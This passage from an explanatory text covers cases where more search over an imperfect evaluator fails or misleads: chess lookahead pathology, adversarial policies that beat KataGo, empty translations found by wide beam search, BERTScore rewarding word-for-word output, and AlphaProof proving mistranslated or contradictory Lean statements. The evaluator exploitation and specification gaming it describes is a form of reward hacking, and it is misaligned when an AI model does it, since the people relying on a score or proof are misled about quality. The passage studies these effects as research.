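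To test this explanation, Nau kept the same moves and evaluator and changed only how the board was filled. Every branch of the game tree received a random value of +1 or −1, and a square was marked 1 if the values on the path to it had a positive sum. Neighbouring positions share most of their path, so their values are related. With 14 moves to go, a one-move search now chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, a six-move search 95 per cent and a twelve-move search 98 per cent.

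In the calculation above, related values mean that a strong position often has several winning moves, and the search misjudges the position only if it misjudges all of them. But this can't be the whole explanation for chess. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, used a strong chess program to judge moves in large samples of positions. In 40 to 50 per cent of the positions, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to a correct move changed which side was ahead.

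In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues later tried to determine which factors affect look-ahead pathology. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's summary, the pathology is most pronounced when there are many moves per position, the values of neighbouring positions are unrelated, and the evaluator gives only a few distinct scores. It is uncommon in real games but occurs in some parts of chess and some versions of the board game Kalah.

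Monte Carlo tree search can also get worse with more search, even if its evaluator is perfect. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove this for artificial games in which every mistake is fatal. If the search explores very widely, a move's score is close to the average result over all the positions below it, and this average becomes nearly the same for good and bad moves as the tree gets deeper. But for a search of 1,000 positions, the theorem requires an exploration constant of about 8,500, compared with 1.25 in *AIRL-S*. In experiments, they also found that more search led to worse decisions under a wide range of conditions, but again in artificial games.

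Search in chess also benefits from reaching positions whose outcome is certain. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, measured this with endgame tablebases, which list the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a program with a neural network that proposes moves and estimates the value of positions. A mistake was any move that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Adding up their results for six endgames with four pieces, a total of 20.6 million positions, gives these numbers of mistakes:

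| Network | No search | 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, from early in training | 2,061,880 (10%) | 171,936 (0.8%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.2%) | 714 (0.003%) |

Search cut mistakes by a factor of 12 with the weak network and 67 with the strong one. But the weak network with search still made more than three times as many mistakes as the strong network without search. The networks differ in both the moves they propose and the values they estimate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect.

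A small search sometimes introduced a mistake. In one position the network ranked the winning move first, but its value estimate was slightly higher for a move that only draws (0.146 against 0.105). Searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose the drawing move. At about 2,200 simulations the tree was deep enough to confirm the win, and from 2,700 on the program played correctly. In another position, where the network's own first choice was wrong, the search needed about 12,000 simulations to find a winning move. These endgames are short enough for a search to reach the end and correct the evaluator's errors, which is rarely possible in the middle of a game.

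### Errors that survive ten million simulations

In Go, researchers have looked for positions that a strong evaluator misjudges. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

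| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With a search of 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Increasing the search to ten million simulations reduced the adversary's success, but KataGo still lost most games against it. A single move then takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

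KataGo's value network typically estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Search can correct this estimate only if it reaches the capture, and it probably puts little effort into lines of play that the network rates as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that search makes a program more robust, but that search alone can't make it fully robust.

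KataGo's developer then added positions with such rings to the training data. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new adversaries against the improved networks. One used a variant of the same trick to win 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 network, which used 65,536 simulations per move. Another exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It won 91 per cent of games against an earlier network at 512 simulations but did much worse against larger searches. More search therefore helps against some errors much more than others.

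Tseng and colleagues also spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The final version of KataGo almost always beat the adversaries it had trained against, given enough search, but the last new adversary still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 simulations. A human expert could learn to use the attacks.

These results show that an evaluator's average performance is a poor guide to its worst errors. KataGo's value network is accurate enough for superhuman play against ordinary opponents, who rarely create the positions it misjudges. A search that maximises an evaluator's score over a language model's outputs can find such errors even though no opponent is looking for them.

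### Translation and the empty sentence

In machine translation, the usual evaluator was the translation model's own probability, and beam search kept the partial translations with the highest probability. The program could compute this score exactly, but a more probable translation is not always a better one.

Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles reported in 2017 that translations got worse when the beam became too wide. In 2019, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne devised an exact search for the most probable output. Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues (2021) recount in *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search* that the model's most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences.

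A wide beam search can return an empty translation because every additional word lowers the probability of the whole. If a model gives each word of a good 20-word translation a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of 0.7^20, or about 0.0008. If the model gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping before the first word, the empty translation is more probable than the good one. A beam of width four would normally discard the empty translation at the first step, because several possible first words are more probable than stopping. A much wider beam keeps it, and its probability stays at 0.001 while those of the other candidates fall with every word.

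The same model would produce the empty translation only once in a thousand random samples, so its probabilities may be good enough for sampling but still unsafe to maximise. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the translations were good because the search was imperfect.

Leblond and colleagues tried searching for a measure of quality directly. One measure was BLEU, which counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with a human translation. The human translation isn't available during the search, so a value network had to predict the final BLEU score. The other measure, multilingual BERTScore, uses a neural network to compare the translation with the original sentence, so the search can compute it for any finished output. For English to German, the results were:

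| Method | BLEU | Multilingual BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable word at each step | 26.0 | 83.0 |
| Beam search by probability | 27.8 | 83.4 |
| Beam search with a value network | 27.2 | 85.1 |
| Monte Carlo tree search with a value network | 27.5 | 85.0 |
| Monte Carlo tree search with the actual score | not possible | 85.8 |
| Human translation | 100 | 81.4 |

For BLEU, the value-guided methods did no better than ordinary beam search, although they used about 12 times as much computation. Leblond and colleagues measured the value network's error to find out why, which few developers of such systems have done. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by an average of 0.112 for partial translations and 0.111 for finished ones, so looking ahead was not the main difficulty. When they gave the network the human translation, the error for finished outputs fell to 0.002. Without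 it, the network had to estimate what a good translation would be, which is the translation problem itself.

With this inaccurate value network, more search soon stopped improving BLEU and then made it worse. When the search had direct access to BERTScore, more search kept raising that score. For English to French, choosing the best of many sampled translations gave a BERTScore of 86.1 at a budget of 50 network calls per word or word fragment and 86.9 at 300.

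The human translations had a lower BERTScore than the output of the simplest method, so the measure must reward something other than quality, and a rising score does not show that the translations were improving. Leblond and colleagues suggest that BERTScore favours word-for-word translation. In one English-to-French test, searching for a high BERTScore also raised BLEU to 40.3, compared with 39.2 for beam search. With a larger budget, the translations became less natural, as usually happens when a search exploits its evaluator, but the evidence for this decline is an informal observation. The models in all these studies were tiny by current standards, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

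### AlphaProof and an exact final check

In theorem proving, a computer can check the finished output exactly. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines such a checker with a learned value estimate (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. Each step is a command, called a tactic, that changes the list of statements still to be proved.

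A neural network with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates how many more are needed to complete the proof. This estimate is a distance to the goal, like the heuristic in A\*. The search converts an estimate of n steps into a score of γ^(n−1), where γ is a constant less than 1. It explores using a form of Monte Carlo tree search that also favours tactics to which the network assigns high probability.

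Several features of the search limit the damage from a wrong estimate:

- Lean rejects any tactic that is invalid in the current state, so the search wastes no further effort on it.
- The search keeps the whole tree until it finds a proof or runs out of budget. A good branch with a poor score has to wait, but the search doesn't permanently discard it.
- The network proposes more tactics at states that the search visits often, so a necessary step missing from the first proposals can still appear later.
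- When a proof splits into several parts, the search concentrates on the one that looks hardest. If that part is impossible, there is no point in proving the others.

Finally, Lean rechecks the complete proof from the beginning and confirms that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms. If Lean is sound, an error in the value estimate can waste time but can't produce a false proof.

AlphaProof's value estimate is unusual because it was trained without examples labelled as dead ends. The network learned from successful proofs and disproofs how far a provable statement is from its proof, but the developers discarded the failed attempts. The theorems on A\* and on sampling with backtracking assume that the evaluator recognises dead ends. AlphaProof has to detect them by searching them, until the bonus for seldom-tried tactics moves the search elsewhere.

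AlphaProof can also try to disprove a statement. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, some problems required an answer as well as a proof. A language model suggested 500 possible answers for each of these, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. It refuted 99 per cent of the wrong answers to the first problem, 98 per cent for the second and 7 per cent for the sixth. Lean checked every refutation, so this filter never rejected a correct answer. But the share of wrong answers it let through ranged from 1 to 93 per cent across the three problems, so no single error rate could describe it.

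### What search budgets reveal

Hubert and colleagues report how many problems AlphaProof solved at different compute budgets, measured as the average time per problem on one TPU, a chip Google designs for AI. The two hardest test sets were 258 past IMO problems and 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Method | Computation per problem | IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
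| Tree search | 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on related problems, then search | 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on related problems, then search | 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Giving AlphaProof's tree search 360 times as much computation raised the share of problems it solved by about 11 percentage points, or a little more than one point per doubling. For harder problems, AlphaProof generated hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem and trained further on them before searching again. It solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 IMO in this way, each taking two to three days.

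The slow gain from larger searches could mean that the value estimates are poor, that the network seldom proposes the necessary tactics, or that the problems vary widely in difficulty. Separating these causes would require running the same search with a worse value estimate or none, or comparing the estimates with the true distances to a finished proof. The solve rates also can't show whether the search is tractable, because they don't measure how the work grows with the length of the proof.

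Training clearly improved the guidance. The final network solved about 30 per cent of past IMO problems with only 300 simulations, while earlier versions solved fewer even with far larger searches. As in the chess endgames, however, training improved both the proposed steps and the value estimates.

AlphaProof dates from 2024, and by late 2026 AI had produced machine-checked proofs of much harder theorems. A checked proof is conclusive evidence that the theorem holds, but it doesn't record the failed attempts or the method used to find it. The proof alone therefore doesn't show whether the AI used value-guided tree search, or how accurate any evaluator was.

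### Proving the wrong statement

Lean can't check whether a formal statement expresses the intended problem. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who translates a problem without accounting for this may ask for a proof of a different statement.

Hubert and colleagues found errors in the formal problem statements of public test sets. Some statements were false as written, and others had assumptions that contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would correctly accept a short proof that has nothing to do with the intended problem. AlphaProof's search favours short proofs, so it is likely to find and exploit these contradictions.

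Mistranslations were common when a language model wrote the formal statements. On 50 representative IMO problems, AlphaProof's translation system was right on its first attempt 60 per cent of the time overall, 81 per cent in algebra and 33 per cent in combinatorics. The share of proofs that solve the intended problem can be lower still if the wrong statements are easier to prove. Suppose the search proves half of the wrong statements and a fifth of the right ones. With 60 per cent of the translations correct, only 38 per cent of the proofs would solve the intended problem, even though Lean had verified all of them.

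These translation errors did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a valid exercise. Experts translated the 2024 IMO problems by hand, and they did not finish translating one of the combinatorics problems on the first day. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers judged AlphaProof's three proofs under the competition's rules and gave each full marks.
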